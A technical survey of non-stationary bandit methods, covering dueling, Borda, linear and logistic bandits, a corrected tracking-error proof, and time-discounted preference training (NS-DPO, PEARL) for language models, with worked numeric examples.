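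ANACONDA uses the same episodes and random replays as META, the algorithm that restarts when no arm is safe, but it estimates margins from duels. In each round, it draws both arms at random from the active ones. If c arms are active, each ordered pair comes up once in c² rounds on average. To estimate a pair's margin in a round, the learner therefore takes c² times the duel's result if that pair was drawn, or 0 if it wasn't, and subtracts 1/2. It drops an arm if, over any stretch of n rounds, another arm's estimated total margin over it exceeds about K√n times a logarithm.

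If the Condorcet winner changes S times, the regret is of order K√((S+1)T), up to logarithmic factors. This is √K times the rate that DEX3.S reaches when S is known in advance, or about three times for ten arms. The extra factor arises because multiplying rare results by c² makes the estimates noisy.

The test compares each arm with one fixed rival over a stretch of rounds, since the learner doesn't know when the winner changes. If the winner changes many times within the stretch, an arm can lose badly to the current winner yet do about as well as every fixed rival over the whole stretch. ANACONDA's regret bound therefore depends on the total number of changes of winner. For bandits with rewards, META has a better bound that depends only on the number of significant shifts, which occur once keeping any arm would have led to large regret.

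### When learners can track significant shifts

Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, ask whether a dueling learner can do the same. They use the same definition, so an arm has significant regret on a stretch of n rounds if the Condorcet winner's total margin over it reaches √(Kn). They prove that if the only assumption is that each round has a Condorcet winner, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret, even when there are no significant shifts.

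Suppose each question comes at random from one of two equally large groups of users. Group A always prefers short answers to lists. It also prefers short answers to detailed ones, and detailed ones to lists, but by a margin too small to measure over the whole run. Group B's preferences are the reverse.

Detailed answers add almost no regret because they are nearly as good as either group's favourite. Half of the users like short answers best, but the other half always prefer lists, so each short answer adds 1/4 to the regret on average, and so does each list.

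The learner doesn't see which group a user belongs to. Across both groups, every pair of styles splits its duels 50–50, so each result is a fair coin flip. The results would also be fair coin flips in a second world, where short answers are the safe middle style and detailed answers replace them at one extreme, so the learner can't tell the two worlds apart. Averaged over both worlds, a short or detailed answer adds at least 1/8 to the regret per round and a list adds 1/4, so the total regret is at least T/8 in at least one of them.

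This problem would disappear if the learner observed rewards instead of comparisons. If the rewards had the same gaps to each group's favourite, the safe style would earn 1/4 more per round on average than the others, and the learner would see the difference.

Two conditions rule such cases out. Both assume that the arms have a ranking in each round, which may change from round to round. Suppose short answers beat detailed ones 60% of the time, and detailed answers beat lists 60% of the time.

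- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires short answers to beat lists at least 60% of the time, because the margin between the two ends of a ranking must be at least as large as each margin in between.
- The *stochastic triangle inequality* requires them to beat lists at most 70% of the time, because that margin can be no larger than the two smaller ones added together.

Under Bradley-Terry, the figure is 69%, and the model always satisfies both conditions. The two-group example satisfies transitivity but breaks the triangle inequality, because short answers always beat lists in group A while both margins in between are tiny. Suk and Agarwal show that a second construction, which satisfies the triangle inequality but breaks transitivity, leads to the same impossibility, so a learner needs both conditions.

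When both conditions hold, METASWIFT has regret of order √((shifts+1)KT), up to logarithms, without knowing when or how often significant shifts occur. Each round, it compares the current candidate with a random active arm. A given arm therefore meets the candidate about once every K rounds, compared with once every K² rounds in ANACONDA, and this removes the extra √K from the regret. METASWIFT replaces the candidate when another arm's estimated total margin over the sequence of past candidates becomes too large. The learner never has to rank the arms, which would be infeasible if their order kept changing in harmless ways. The two conditions let it infer how far an arm trails the safe arm from how each performs against the candidate.

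The bound, like META's, contains the factor (ln T)³. Even with a constant of 1, the bound for three arms and no shifts exceeds T/2, the largest possible Condorcet regret, until T reaches nearly a billion rounds.

### The price of tracking the Borda winner

Zoghi and colleagues remark that finding the Borda winner needs no special method. A learner can treat the problem as an ordinary bandit, where playing an arm means duelling it against a random opponent. This gives a correct estimate of the arm's Borda score, but the Borda regret also depends on the opponent's score. In the three-style example, the learner has to show lists to find out that detailed answers have a higher Borda score than short ones, because short answers usually beat detailed ones in direct duels. Every duel with lists adds at least 0.2 to the Borda regret.

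To estimate all K scores to within ε, the learner needs about K/ε² duels with random opponents, and each may add a constant amount of regret. Choosing an arm that is worse by ε for the rest of the horizon can add as much as εT. These two amounts are equal when ε = (K/T)^(1/3), where each is K^(1/3) · T^(2/3). This is the best achievable rate for fixed preferences, while the best rate for the Condorcet winner is √(KT). For three arms and 100,000 rounds, the two rates are about 3,100 and 550.

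*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) extends this to changing preferences. Splitting the horizon into S+1 equal stretches with unrelated preferences gives a regret lower bound of order (S+1)^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Their algorithm, METABOSSE, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, with the number of significant Borda shifts in place of S. An arm now has significant regret on a stretch of n rounds if its total Borda regret reaches K^(1/3) · n^(2/3). METABOSSE doesn't need to know the number of shifts, unlike the earlier Borda version of DEX3.S, whose regret bound for fixed preferences was of order T^(5/6).

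METABOSSE also starts random replays, but it still uses dropped arms sometimes, because they have to serve as opponents. At round s of an episode, it starts a replay of m rounds with probability 1/(m^(1/3) · s^(2/3)). An episode of n rounds therefore has about 3(n/m)^(1/3) replays of that length. Each adds about K^(1/3) · m^(2/3) to the regret, so replays of all lengths together add regret of order K^(1/3) · n^(2/3), the same order as the rest of the episode.

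This result needs no ranking of the arms and no Condorcet winner, but it is consistent with the impossibility for Condorcet regret. In the two-group example, detailed answers are not safe by the Borda definition. They trail each group's Borda winner by about 1/6 in every round, if the option itself counts as an opponent, as in Suk and Agarwal. Every style has significant Borda regret after about 650 rounds, so the number of significant shifts grows in proportion to T and the guarantee also becomes linear. Borda regret is easier to track because a learner can always estimate an arm's average chance of beating a random opponent, even if the winner changes every round, whereas Condorcet regret depends on an opponent that the learner has yet to identify.

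### Weighted Borda scores

Suk and Agarwal connect the two definitions with a *weighted Borda score*, a weighted average of an arm's chances of winning against each opponent. Equal weights give the ordinary Borda score. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner, the difference between two arms' scores measures how much better one does against that winner. In the three-style example, with all the weight on short answers, the scores are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.45, and the 0.05 gaps are the Condorcet regrets of the other two styles.

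The learner doesn't know which arm should get the weight, so it tracks K scores for each arm, one for each possible winner. With this method, Suk and Agarwal obtain a Condorcet guarantee under a condition weaker than transitivity. The condition requires a single arm that is at least as likely as any other to beat each opponent. The other arms may beat each other in cycles. The three-style example violates the condition because detailed answers are more likely than short ones to beat lists. When the condition holds, the same arm is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner.

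The regret is then of order (phases)^(1/3) · K^(2/3) · T^(2/3), where a new *phase* starts only when no single arm has stayed close to the winner against all opponents. Close means within (K²/n)^(1/3) after n rounds of the phase, which is 0.1 for three arms and 9,000 rounds. If two nearly equal styles keep changing places, ANACONDA's bound grows with every change of winner, while this bound may not grow because all the changes may fall within a single phase. In that case, for three arms and 100,000 rounds, this bound becomes smaller than ANACONDA's after about 22 changes of winner, ignoring constants and logarithms.

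The next table compares the guarantees for ten arms, 100,000 rounds and nine changes that count under every measure. These changes divide the rounds into ten stretches.

| What the learner tracks | Condition on preferences | Must know the number of changes? | Regret, without constants or logarithms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | a Condorcet winner exists | yes | 3,200 | Saha and Gupta |
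| Condorcet winner | a Condorcet winner exists | no | 10,000 | Kleine Buening and Saha |
| Condorcet winner, significant shifts only | transitivity and triangle inequality | no | 3,200 | Suk and Agarwal, 2023 |
| Condorcet winner, approximate changes only | one arm does best against every opponent | no | 21,500 | Suk and Agarwal, 2024 |
| Borda winner, significant shifts only | none | no | 10,000 | Suk and Agarwal, 2024 |

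If Bradley-Terry describes the users reasonably well, tracking the Condorcet winner has the lowest regret, and the two definitions of the winner agree. If preferences may be cyclic, only the Borda guarantee in the table holds without further assumptions, but adding or removing an option can then change the winner. METABOSSE's running time is also a practical obstacle. For Borda regret it grows like KT², which is about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps for three arms and 100,000 rounds, compared with about 300,000 for DEX3.S.

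The 2024 paper leaves open whether the bounds in the second and fourth rows are the best possible under their conditions. It also leaves open how to track a changing *von Neumann winner*, a random mixture of arms that wins, on average, at least half of its duels against every arm. Such a mixture exists even when preferences are cyclic.

### Comparing nearby settings

In *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) study duels between points in a continuous space, such as two values of a setting that controls the length of an answer. They assume that the loss in each round is a convex function of the point chosen, and that the chance of winning a duel depends on the difference in loss, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

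In each round, the learner draws a random direction and compares two points at a small distance r on either side of its current point. It then moves toward the winner. A single comparison estimates the slope with an error of order 1/r, because two nearby points are almost equally likely to win. Over T rounds, this noise adds regret of order √T / r. A larger r makes the comparison clearer but adds regret of order rT, partly because the learner tries points further from the one it believes is best. Both terms are of order T^(3/4) when r = T^(−1/4).

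If the best setting moves over time, the bound is multiplied by √(1 + P/D), where P is the total distance the best setting moves and D is the width of the space. The bound therefore doubles if the best setting crosses the whole space three times. The learner doesn't need to know P in advance. The method relies on small steps between similar options, so it doesn't work for choosing among a few separate styles.

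Lu and colleagues also bound the regret on any stretch of rounds against the best fixed setting for that stretch. The bound is of order T^(3/4) however short the stretch is. With T = 100,000 total rounds, it is about 5,600 before constants, so it gives no useful guarantee about a change in taste that lasts only a few thousand rounds.

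## Sharing evidence across options with linear and logistic models

Methods that keep separate counts for each arm need fresh results on every arm, and dueling methods may need them on every pair. With many options, the learner can't collect enough of these. Suppose a service describes each answer by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains an example. That gives 1,024 possible styles, so a window of 1,000 rounds holds fewer than one result per style on average.

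A *linear bandit* replaces the separate counts with a few shared weights. Each option has a *feature vector* x of d numbers, and its average reward in round t is x·θₜ, the sum of each feature times its weight in the vector θₜ. Rating one answer that includes an example then gives evidence about all 512 styles that include an example, and the learner estimates ten weights instead of 1,024 averages.

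*A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best achievable regret for fixed weights as order d√T, up to logarithms. The rate for separate arms is √(KT), so by these bounds sharing helps once there are more than d² options. In the example, with 100,000 rounds, the rates are about 3,200 with sharing and 10,000 without. The lower regret depends on the model fitting. If examples improve short answers but spoil long ones, no set of ten weights gives the right averages, and more data won't remove the error.

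### One round of linear UCB

The sliding-window method of Cheung and colleagues has a version for linear rewards.

1. From the last τ rounds, compute the vector u = Σ r x, where r is the reward, and the matrix V = λI + Σ x xᵀ. Entry (i, j) of x xᵀ is feature i times feature j. The term λI adds a small constant to the diagonal so that V always has an inverse.
2. Compute the estimate θ̂ = V⁻¹u. These weights fit the window best in the least-squares sense, with a small penalty on large weights.
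3. Play the option with the largest index, x·θ̂ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x).
4. Store the features and the reward, and delete the entry that is now too old.

The square root is large for options unlike those the learner has recently tried. Separate arms are the special case in which each feature vector has a single 1. V is then diagonal, and the square root for an arm played N times in the window is 1/√(N+λ), much as in ordinary UCB.

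The multiplier β sets the size of a *confidence region*, the set of all weight vectors θ with √((θ−θ̂)ᵀV(θ−θ̂)) ≤ β. With two features, the region is an ellipse around the estimate. An option's index is the highest average reward that any weights in the region would give it. For rewards between 0 and 1, feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most b, the theory sets

β = b√λ + ½√(2 ln(T/δ) + d ln(1 + τ/(λd))).

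If the weights haven't changed within the window, the region then contains the true ones with probability at least 1−δ.

*Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) gives the discounted version, D-LinUCB. It multiplies each round's contribution to V and u by γ once for every round that has passed since. The square root in the index becomes √(xᵀV⁻¹ṼV⁻¹x), where Ṽ is V computed with squared weights. Ṽ accounts for the lower noise of a discounted average, which the bonus in discounted UCB ignores. A variant in *Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Kim and Tewari, 2019) replaces β with a new random number each round.

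Suppose the two features measure how much an answer explains and how much it illustrates. Style A is (1, 0), style B is (0, 1) and style C is (0.6, 0.8). The service used A in rounds 1 and 2, with results 1 and 0, and B in rounds 3 and 4, with results 1 and 1. Let λ = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.8. The four rounds have weights 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, so V has 2.152 and 2.8 on its diagonal, u is (0.512, 1.8) and θ̂ is (0.238, 0.643).

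| Method | A: estimate + bonus | B: estimate + bonus | C: estimate + bonus | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | 0.238 + 0.601 = 0.839 | 0.643 + 0.580 = 1.223 | 0.657 + 0.588 = 1.245 | C |
| Sliding window, τ = 3 | 0 + 0.707 = 0.707 | 0.667 + 0.577 = 1.244 | 0.533 + 0.627 = 1.160 | B |

The discounted learner picks C, which it has never tried. C's bonus is smaller than A's because the evidence on A and B also applies to C. The sliding window no longer includes A's only success, which lowers the estimate for C as well. If C now fails, the discounted learner updates V to γV + x xᵀ + (1−γ)λI and u to γu. A's estimate drops from 0.24 to 0.08 and B's from 0.64 to 0.45, although the learner played neither in that round.

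### Learning error and tracking error

Zhao and colleagues split the error of the estimate into two parts. For a window, θ̂ − θₜ is the sum of

- a *tracking error*, V⁻¹ Σ x xᵀ(θₛ − θₜ), which comes from rounds s in which the weights differed from today's, and
- a *learning error*, V⁻¹(Σ noise × x − λθₜ), which comes from noise and the penalty on large weights.

These correspond to staleness and noise for separate arms. The bonus covers the learning error. The bonuses add up to order d√τ over τ rounds, so they add order dT/√τ to the regret over the whole run.

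Let P be the *path length* of the weights, the total distance that θₜ moves over the run. The early papers claimed that the tracking error is at most the distance the weights moved inside the window. As with separate arms, tracking would then add at most about τP to the regret. The two terms are equal at τ = (dT/P)^(2/3), which gives a regret bound of order d^(2/3) · P^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Cheung and colleagues had proved a lower bound of the same order, so the problem looked solved.

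### The step that fails

When each arm is estimated separately, its windowed average reward differs from its current mean, apart from noise, by at most the amount that mean has moved during the window. This bound can fail badly when arms share features.

Suppose a service uses a style with features (0.1, 0.99) for 1,000 rounds and then a nearly identical style, (0, 1), for 2,000 rounds. The first weight is always 0, and the second falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at the switch. Without noise, the first style earns 0.495 per round and the second earns 0.4. Least squares assumes fixed weights, so it attributes the 0.095 difference in reward to the 0.1 difference in the first feature. With λ = 1 and a window that covers all 3,000 rounds, it estimates the first weight as 0.86, an error more than eight times the change in the second weight.

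The proof had to show that the matrix V⁻¹W never lengthens a vector, where W is the part of Σ x xᵀ from before a change. It relied on *eigenvalues*, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors whose direction it preserves. V⁻¹W has the same eigenvalues as a certain symmetric matrix, all between 0 and 1. A symmetric matrix with eigenvalues in this range never lengthens a vector, but V⁻¹W is usually not symmetric, and a nonsymmetric matrix with such eigenvalues can lengthen one. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, yet it turns the vector (1, 1) into (−9, 1).

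The claim cannot be proved, because Zhao and colleagues construct windows in which V⁻¹W lengthens some vector by a factor of at least 0.056√τ. The computed factor is 5.9 for 3,000 rounds and 18.5 for 30,000. In these windows, as in the example above, the learner plays one option early and a nearly parallel one later.

Cheung and colleagues made the mistake first, and it also appears in the D-LinUCB paper, Kim and Tewari's paper and the 2020 conference version of Zhao and colleagues' paper. Touati and Vincent (2020) published a repair in a later version of *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* and credit Peng Zhao with noticing the mistake first. Zhao and Lijun Zhang independently published the same repair shortly afterwards. According to Touati and Vincent, Cheung and colleagues then revised their paper to assume that the feature vectors of any two options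 are orthogonal (at right angles), which makes V⁻¹W symmetric and the original step valid. Separate arms satisfy this condition, so the window results for K arms still hold.

### The repaired rate

The repair bounds the lengthening instead of denying it. Touati and Vincent show that each movement of the weights adds at most √(dτ/λ) times its length to the tracking error. Tracking then adds order √d · τ^(3/2) · P to the regret. It equals the learning term at

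τ = d^(1/4) · √(T/P),

and the regret is of order d^(7/8) · P^(1/4) · T^(3/4). For ten features, 100,000 rounds and P = 1, the recommended window shrinks from 10,000 rounds to about 560. The bound, without constants and logarithms, rises from 10,000 to 42,000.

This is an upper bound on the regret, so the algorithms may do better. In the example, an option with features (1, 0) would have an estimated reward of 0.86 when its true reward is 0. Without the bonuses, nine failures would bring its estimate below those of the other two styles. The learner corrects this error by choosing the option and seeing it fail, but the proof counts the error in every round. Zhao and colleagues aren't sure whether the gap to the lower bound comes from the analysis or from the algorithms.

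The simulations had two features, 20 options and 50,000 rounds, and every method's memory length was set to ten times the value from the new formula. When the weights moved along a half-circle, the new formula gave 150 rounds, so the tests used 1,500. The old formula gives about 1,000, so these tests provide little evidence about the window the repaired theory recommends. D-LinUCB had the lowest regret under this gradual change. Under abrupt changes, the sliding-window method and a method that restarts every τ rounds did better. Restarting has the same repaired bound and stores no past results, while D-LinUCB took nearly twice as long to run because it maintains two matrices.

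The mistake doesn't affect the rate for breakpoints. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* bounds the estimation error only in rounds whose whole window lies after the last breakpoint, where the tracking error is zero. The learner loses at most about Sτ in the other rounds. Choosing τ to balance this loss against the estimation term dT/√τ gives regret of order d^(2/3) · S^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

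Not knowing P does not worsen the repaired rate, because the regret of order T^(3/4) that bandit over bandit adds is no larger than the main term. This added regret mattered when the target was T^(2/3). Wei and Luo claim that MASTER achieves T^(2/3) for drifting weights without knowing P, but their proof is in doubt. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* lists other methods for linear rewards that need no advance knowledge of changes and restart when they detect one.

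### Yes-or-no answers

A linear model can predict that 110% of users will like an answer. The *logistic model* avoids this by passing the score x·θ through a curve that stays between 0 and 1:

chance of a yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·θ)).

The curve is steepest at a score of 0, where raising the score by 0.5 raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 62%. At a score of 3, the same increase raises it only from 95% to 97%. Results from options that nearly everyone likes or nearly everyone dislikes therefore provide little information about the weights.

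Regret bounds depend on this through c, the smallest slope of the curve over the possible scores. If the weight vector has length at most 1, c is about 0.2. If the maximum length is 3, c is about 0.045, and it keeps shrinking exponentially as the maximum grows. Early bounds for logistic rewards grew in proportion to 1/c, which is about 22 for a maximum length of 3.

Pairwise comparisons fit the same model. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their scores. If the scores are linear in the features, this difference is

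x_A·θ − x_B·θ = (x_A − x_B)·θ,

so a duel is a yes-or-no result for an imaginary option with features x_A − x_B. With θ = (1, 2), the three styles of the earlier example have scores of 1, 2 and 2.2. The difference between C and B is (0.6, −0.2), which gives a score of 0.2, so C wins 55% of these duels. A learner with ten options then estimates d weights instead of 45 separate win rates. Any feature that both answers share cancels, so the duel gives no evidence about its weight.

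*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lets the scores depend on time and discounts old comparisons when fitting them. The estimation method carries over to duels, but the selection rule does not. A logistic learner that maximized the chance of a yes would keep showing users C against A, the worst style, because C wins that duel 77% of the time. It needs a rule designed for duels, such as choosing a candidate first and then its strongest challenger.

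### Discounting without storing the past

With linear rewards, a discounted learner can update running totals and discard the individual results. The logistic model has no formula that allows this, so earlier discounted methods for it refit the weights to every past result in each round, and their memory use grows with the number of rounds. Several of these methods also include a step that no known algorithm solves in reasonable time.

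In *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, Lee and Oh (2026) avoid both problems. Their algorithm, DOMD-GLB, stores only the current weights θₜ and a matrix H, for a total of 110 numbers when there are ten features. H measures how much recent evidence there is about each direction in feature space.

1. Play the option with the largest x·θₜ + β√(xᵀH⁻¹x), and observe the result r.
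2. Age the matrix: A = γH + (1−γ)λI.
3. Approximate the error of the new result by a quadratic function around θₜ. Choose new weights that reduce this error but stay close to θₜ, where A determines how costly it is to move in each direction.
4. Set H to A plus x xᵀ times the slope of the logistic curve at the new score.

With a single feature equal to 1, a current weight of 0 and a weight limit of 1, a success raises the weight by (1 − 0.5) / (0.25 + A/2), which is about 0.065 when A is 15 and about 0.007 when A is 150. Old evidence fades from A, so new results change the weights more in directions the learner hasn't tested recently.

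For weights with path length P, the regret is at most of order

d^(3/4) · P^(1/4) · T^(3/4) / √c,

and for S breakpoints it is at most of order

d^(2/3) · S^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / c^(1/3),

up to logarithms. At length 3, the factors for c are 4.7 and 2.8 instead of 22. The drift bound has the same order as the best earlier bound for a discounted method. For breakpoints, an earlier method has a bound without c, but it relies on the intractable step.

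The designer has to know P or S to set γ. With ten features, 100,000 rounds and weights of length at most 1, the formulas give a memory of about 1,400 rounds for P = 1 and 6,800 for S = 1. A single jump of length 1 fits both descriptions, so the recommended memory depends heavily on whether the designer uses P or S.

The theorem also requires a large λ, about 137 in this case. With λ this large, a single result moves the weights by only about 0.01, so the learner adapts slowly after a change even when γ is small.

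Lee and Oh tested DOMD-GLB over 5,000 rounds with five features and 30 new options in every round. The weights either went once around a circle or changed sign halfway through. They cut every method's theoretical bonus to a fifth because the full bonuses are too cautious in practice. DOMD-GLB had the lowest regret in every setting. MASTER's regret grew almost linearly, but its guarantee covers only a fixed set of options.

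## Discounting old comparisons when training a language model

Developers usually train a language model on a fixed set of comparisons, which people may have made over months or years. If tastes changed during that time, some of the old labels are now wrong. NS-DPO, Son and colleagues' method, gives older comparisons less weight, much as discounted UCB does with older rewards.

### How comparisons train a language model

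Each comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that a person preferred. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, usually under the Bradley-Terry model. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from a *reference model*, normally the same language model before this stage. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. The language model that best balances score and penalty gives each answer a probability that depends on its score, so the probabilities imply the scores:

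score = κ ln(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt.

Here κ is the strength of the penalty. Son and colleagues call it τ, which in this report means the window. DPO adjusts the language model until the implied scores predict the labels. The loss for one comparison is ln(1 + e^(−h)), where h is the winner's implied score minus the loser's. The constant cancels in this subtraction, and the loss is small when the winner already has a much higher score.

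With κ = 0.1, the value used in the language-model experiments below, a 73% chance of winning requires h = 1. The winner's probability must then rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the loser's. If the winner is 200 words long, raising the probability of each word by about 5% is enough, because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities.

### Weighting each comparison by its age

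NS-DPO uses a Bradley-Terry model whose scores can change at every time step t. The developer wants the scores for the present, step T, but has only comparisons from steps 1 to T−1. NS-DPO therefore fits the present scores to all the comparisons and multiplies the loss of each one by

γ^(T−t−1).

The latest comparisons have weight 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison ten steps older has weight 0.60, and one 50 steps older has weight 0.08. If γ is 1, the method is ordinary DPO. The weights add almost nothing to the computing time, but every comparison needs a date.

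NS-DPO learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't choose which answers people compare. It therefore needs no confidence bonus and incurs no regret from retrying poor options, as a bandit algorithm does after forgetting old data. But it also can't collect new comparisons where its data are old. If nobody compared answers with and without examples after tastes changed, the only labels about that feature are old. Discounting reduces the weight of all these labels, but the majority preference among them stays the same.

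### What the guarantee covers

Son and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified language model, in which an answer's probability is proportional to e^(x·θ). The features x are fixed, and training sets only the d weights in θ. The proof assumes a known *drift budget*, B, which caps the path length of the best weights. The recommended discount factor is

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)),

which amounts to a memory of √(dT/B) steps. The bound limits the expected reward that the trained model loses at step T compared with the best model for that step. It is of order d√B / n^(1/4), up to logarithms, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. With fixed preferences, standard methods have bounds of order 1/√n, which need only four times as many.

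The NS-DPO bound can't hold for every drift that its assumptions allow. Suppose preferences reverse between the last training step and the present, step T. A fixed B allows this reversal however large the dataset is. The training data and the trained model are the same as if nothing had changed, so the loss at step T doesn't shrink as n grows, even though the bound shrinks to zero. A bandit learner faces the same risk, but its regret adds up over all rounds, so one late jump has little effect on the total, whereas the NS-DPO theorem bounds the loss at step T alone.

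The n^(−1/4) rate is plausible when the drift is steady. The weights then move by about B/T per step, or √(dB/T) over the whole memory, and this total shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The memory holds on the order of √(dT/B) comparisons for estimating d weights, so the noise is of order (dB/T)^(1/4). Since n grows in proportion to T, the noise shrinks as n^(−1/4).

### A rotation over 100 steps

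The first experiment uses the simplified model with eight weights and 16 possible answers, and has 20 comparisons in each of 100 steps. The true weights stay fixed for the first third of the run, rotate 90 degrees during the middle third, and then stay fixed again. Son and colleagues tested the trained models on preferences at step 101 and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured *reward accuracy*, the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implied score.

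NS-DPO did much better than ordinary DPO, as did SW-DPO, a version that trains only on the most recent steps. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 80% for γ between 0.5 and 0.97. The weights move a total distance of about 3.14, so the formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, which is inside this range.

SW-DPO was more sensitive to its window length. It did best with a window of 33 steps, which covers almost exactly the period since the rotation ended. A window of ten steps reached a similar result but needed more training, and windows longer than 33 steps did worse because they included conflicting labels. With the best window, SW-DPO was about as accurate as NS-DPO but took more training steps. This problem suits a window unusually well, because all comparisons from the last third agree with the test.

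### Tests on a language model

For the remaining experiments, Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. It is several generations old, so its accuracy doesn't indicate how well current systems would perform, but the comparison between weighted and unweighted training is more informative.

One dataset uses surveys on global issues with answers from many countries. The labels follow opinion in the United States for the first 33 steps, shift gradually during the next third, and then follow opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Son and colleagues kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. On new questions, NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 predicted the target country's preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time and 50% for guessing. Writing the time step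 into the prompt and training with ordinary DPO did not help much.

Two other datasets contain sudden changes. In the first, with 10,000 training comparisons, the reward model PairRM labels the pairs until step 51, 66 or 81, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labels them from then on. The experiments vary the share of pairs on which the two models disagree from 50% to 100%. In the second, with 15,000 comparisons, the labels first favour the more helpful answer and later the safer one.

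NS-DPO had the largest advantage, up to about 20 points of accuracy, when the change came late and reversed most of the labels. When 70% or fewer of the labels changed, it did about as well as DPO. The next table shows why the timing matters, assuming the comparisons are spread evenly over the steps.

| Change at step | Share of comparisons made after the change | Their share of the total weight, γ = 0.95 | γ set from the change point |
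|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% | 0.91 |
| 66 | 35% | 84% | 0.86 |
| 81 | 20% | 65% | 0.76 |

Ordinary DPO gives every comparison the same weight, so after a change at step 81 the outdated labels outnumber the current ones four to one. Discounting with γ = 0.95 gives the current labels almost two thirds of the weight.

The last column applies to the helpfulness and safety data, where Son and colleagues used

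γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − change point).

This formula requires the date of the change. It gives a comparison from the change point less than 1% of the weight of the newest one, so the labels from after the change have more than 99% of the total weight. A developer who knew the date could delete the older data instead. The formula also fails for a change after step 95, because γ would be negative. The results on this dataset therefore show how well discounting works when the date of the change is known. The survey and PairRM experiments use one fixed γ, so they are better evidence for ordinary use.

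Son and colleagues also tested a gradual move from helpfulness to safety, in which NS-DPO beat DPO by more than ten points. (The formula they print for the gradual stretch has its two weights the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.)

When the PairRM labels were left out, so that preferences stayed the same over time, NS-DPO matched DPO. Son and colleagues conclude that discounting does no harm when it is unnecessary, but that may depend on having plenty of data. With γ = 0.95 and 100 comparisons per step, the weights on 10,000 comparisons add up to only about 2,000. Losing that much evidence could reduce accuracy on a small dataset, or on one where each topic appears only a few times.

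All the drift in these experiments is simulated. The labels come from reward models or from a blend of two countries' surveys, not from people whose preferences changed during data collection. Reward accuracy measures only how well the model ranks two given answers, not whether people prefer the answers it writes.

### Forgetting only what has gone wrong

Someone who starts to prefer longer answers probably still wants them to be accurate. Discounting by age weakens the evidence for both preferences.

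Training on one batch of comparisons after another also causes forgetting, but at a rate the developer doesn't set. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) runs DPO on one objective at a time and tests every objective after each stage. Its results suggest that earlier preferences change mainly as a side effect of updates to the model's shared weights or because some objectives give a stronger training signal, and less because new comparisons directly conflict with old ones. A developer who trains this way can't assume that only outdated preferences will fade.

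In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) return to the bandit setting. Their learner picks one of several ready-made answers for a user, rather than training a language model, and sees the user's rating of only that answer.

1. A small neural network turns the user's features and each answer's features into a vector g of 128 numbers, from which it predicts the rating.
2. The learner picks the answer with the highest value of prediction + 4e√(gᵀA⁻¹g). The matrix A measures the evidence in each direction, as V does in linear UCB, and e is a running average of the prediction errors for this user.
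3. After the rating arrives, the learner adds g gᵀ to A, which lowers the bonus for similar answers.
4. If the prediction error is larger than e, the learner also adds 0.01 × error² × g gᵀ to A⁻¹. This raises the uncertainty again, but only in the direction of g. A cap stops it from exceeding its starting value.
5. The learner replaces e with 0.3e + 0.7 × error.

Suppose there are only two directions, length and formality, and each has an entry of 0.01 in A⁻¹. The learner picks an answer with g = (1, 0), and its prediction is wrong by 0.6. The entry for length rises to about 0.0135, and the entry for formality stays at 0.01. Discounting A with γ = 0.99 would take about 30 rounds without new evidence to raise the entry for length that much, and it would raise the entry for formality by the same amount.

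The main test uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy trained the network on half of each person's data, then simulated a change by inverting all of some users' ratings, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, after half of the users had changed and the learner had gone through the data ten times.

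| Method | What it forgets | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL | evidence in directions with surprising errors | 0.641 |
| Restarting when errors are high | all evidence in A | 0.621 |
| PEARL without step 4 | nothing in A | 0.616 |
| Discounting A, γ = 0.999 | all evidence in A, slowly | 0.614 |
| Highest prediction, no bonus | not applicable | 0.601 |
| Discounting A, γ = 0.99 | all evidence in A, faster | 0.581 |
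| Window of 1,000 interactions | everything older | 0.560 |
| Random choice | not applicable | 0.542 |

Selective forgetting adds 2.5 points over the same method without it, and PEARL comes within 0.3 points of the no-bonus method when preferences don't change. These results are good evidence that a short uniform memory is a bad fit for many users with separate preferences. A window of 1,000 interactions holds fewer than one result per user on average. The window method also lacked the user features that PEARL had, although PEARL without them still reached 0.612.

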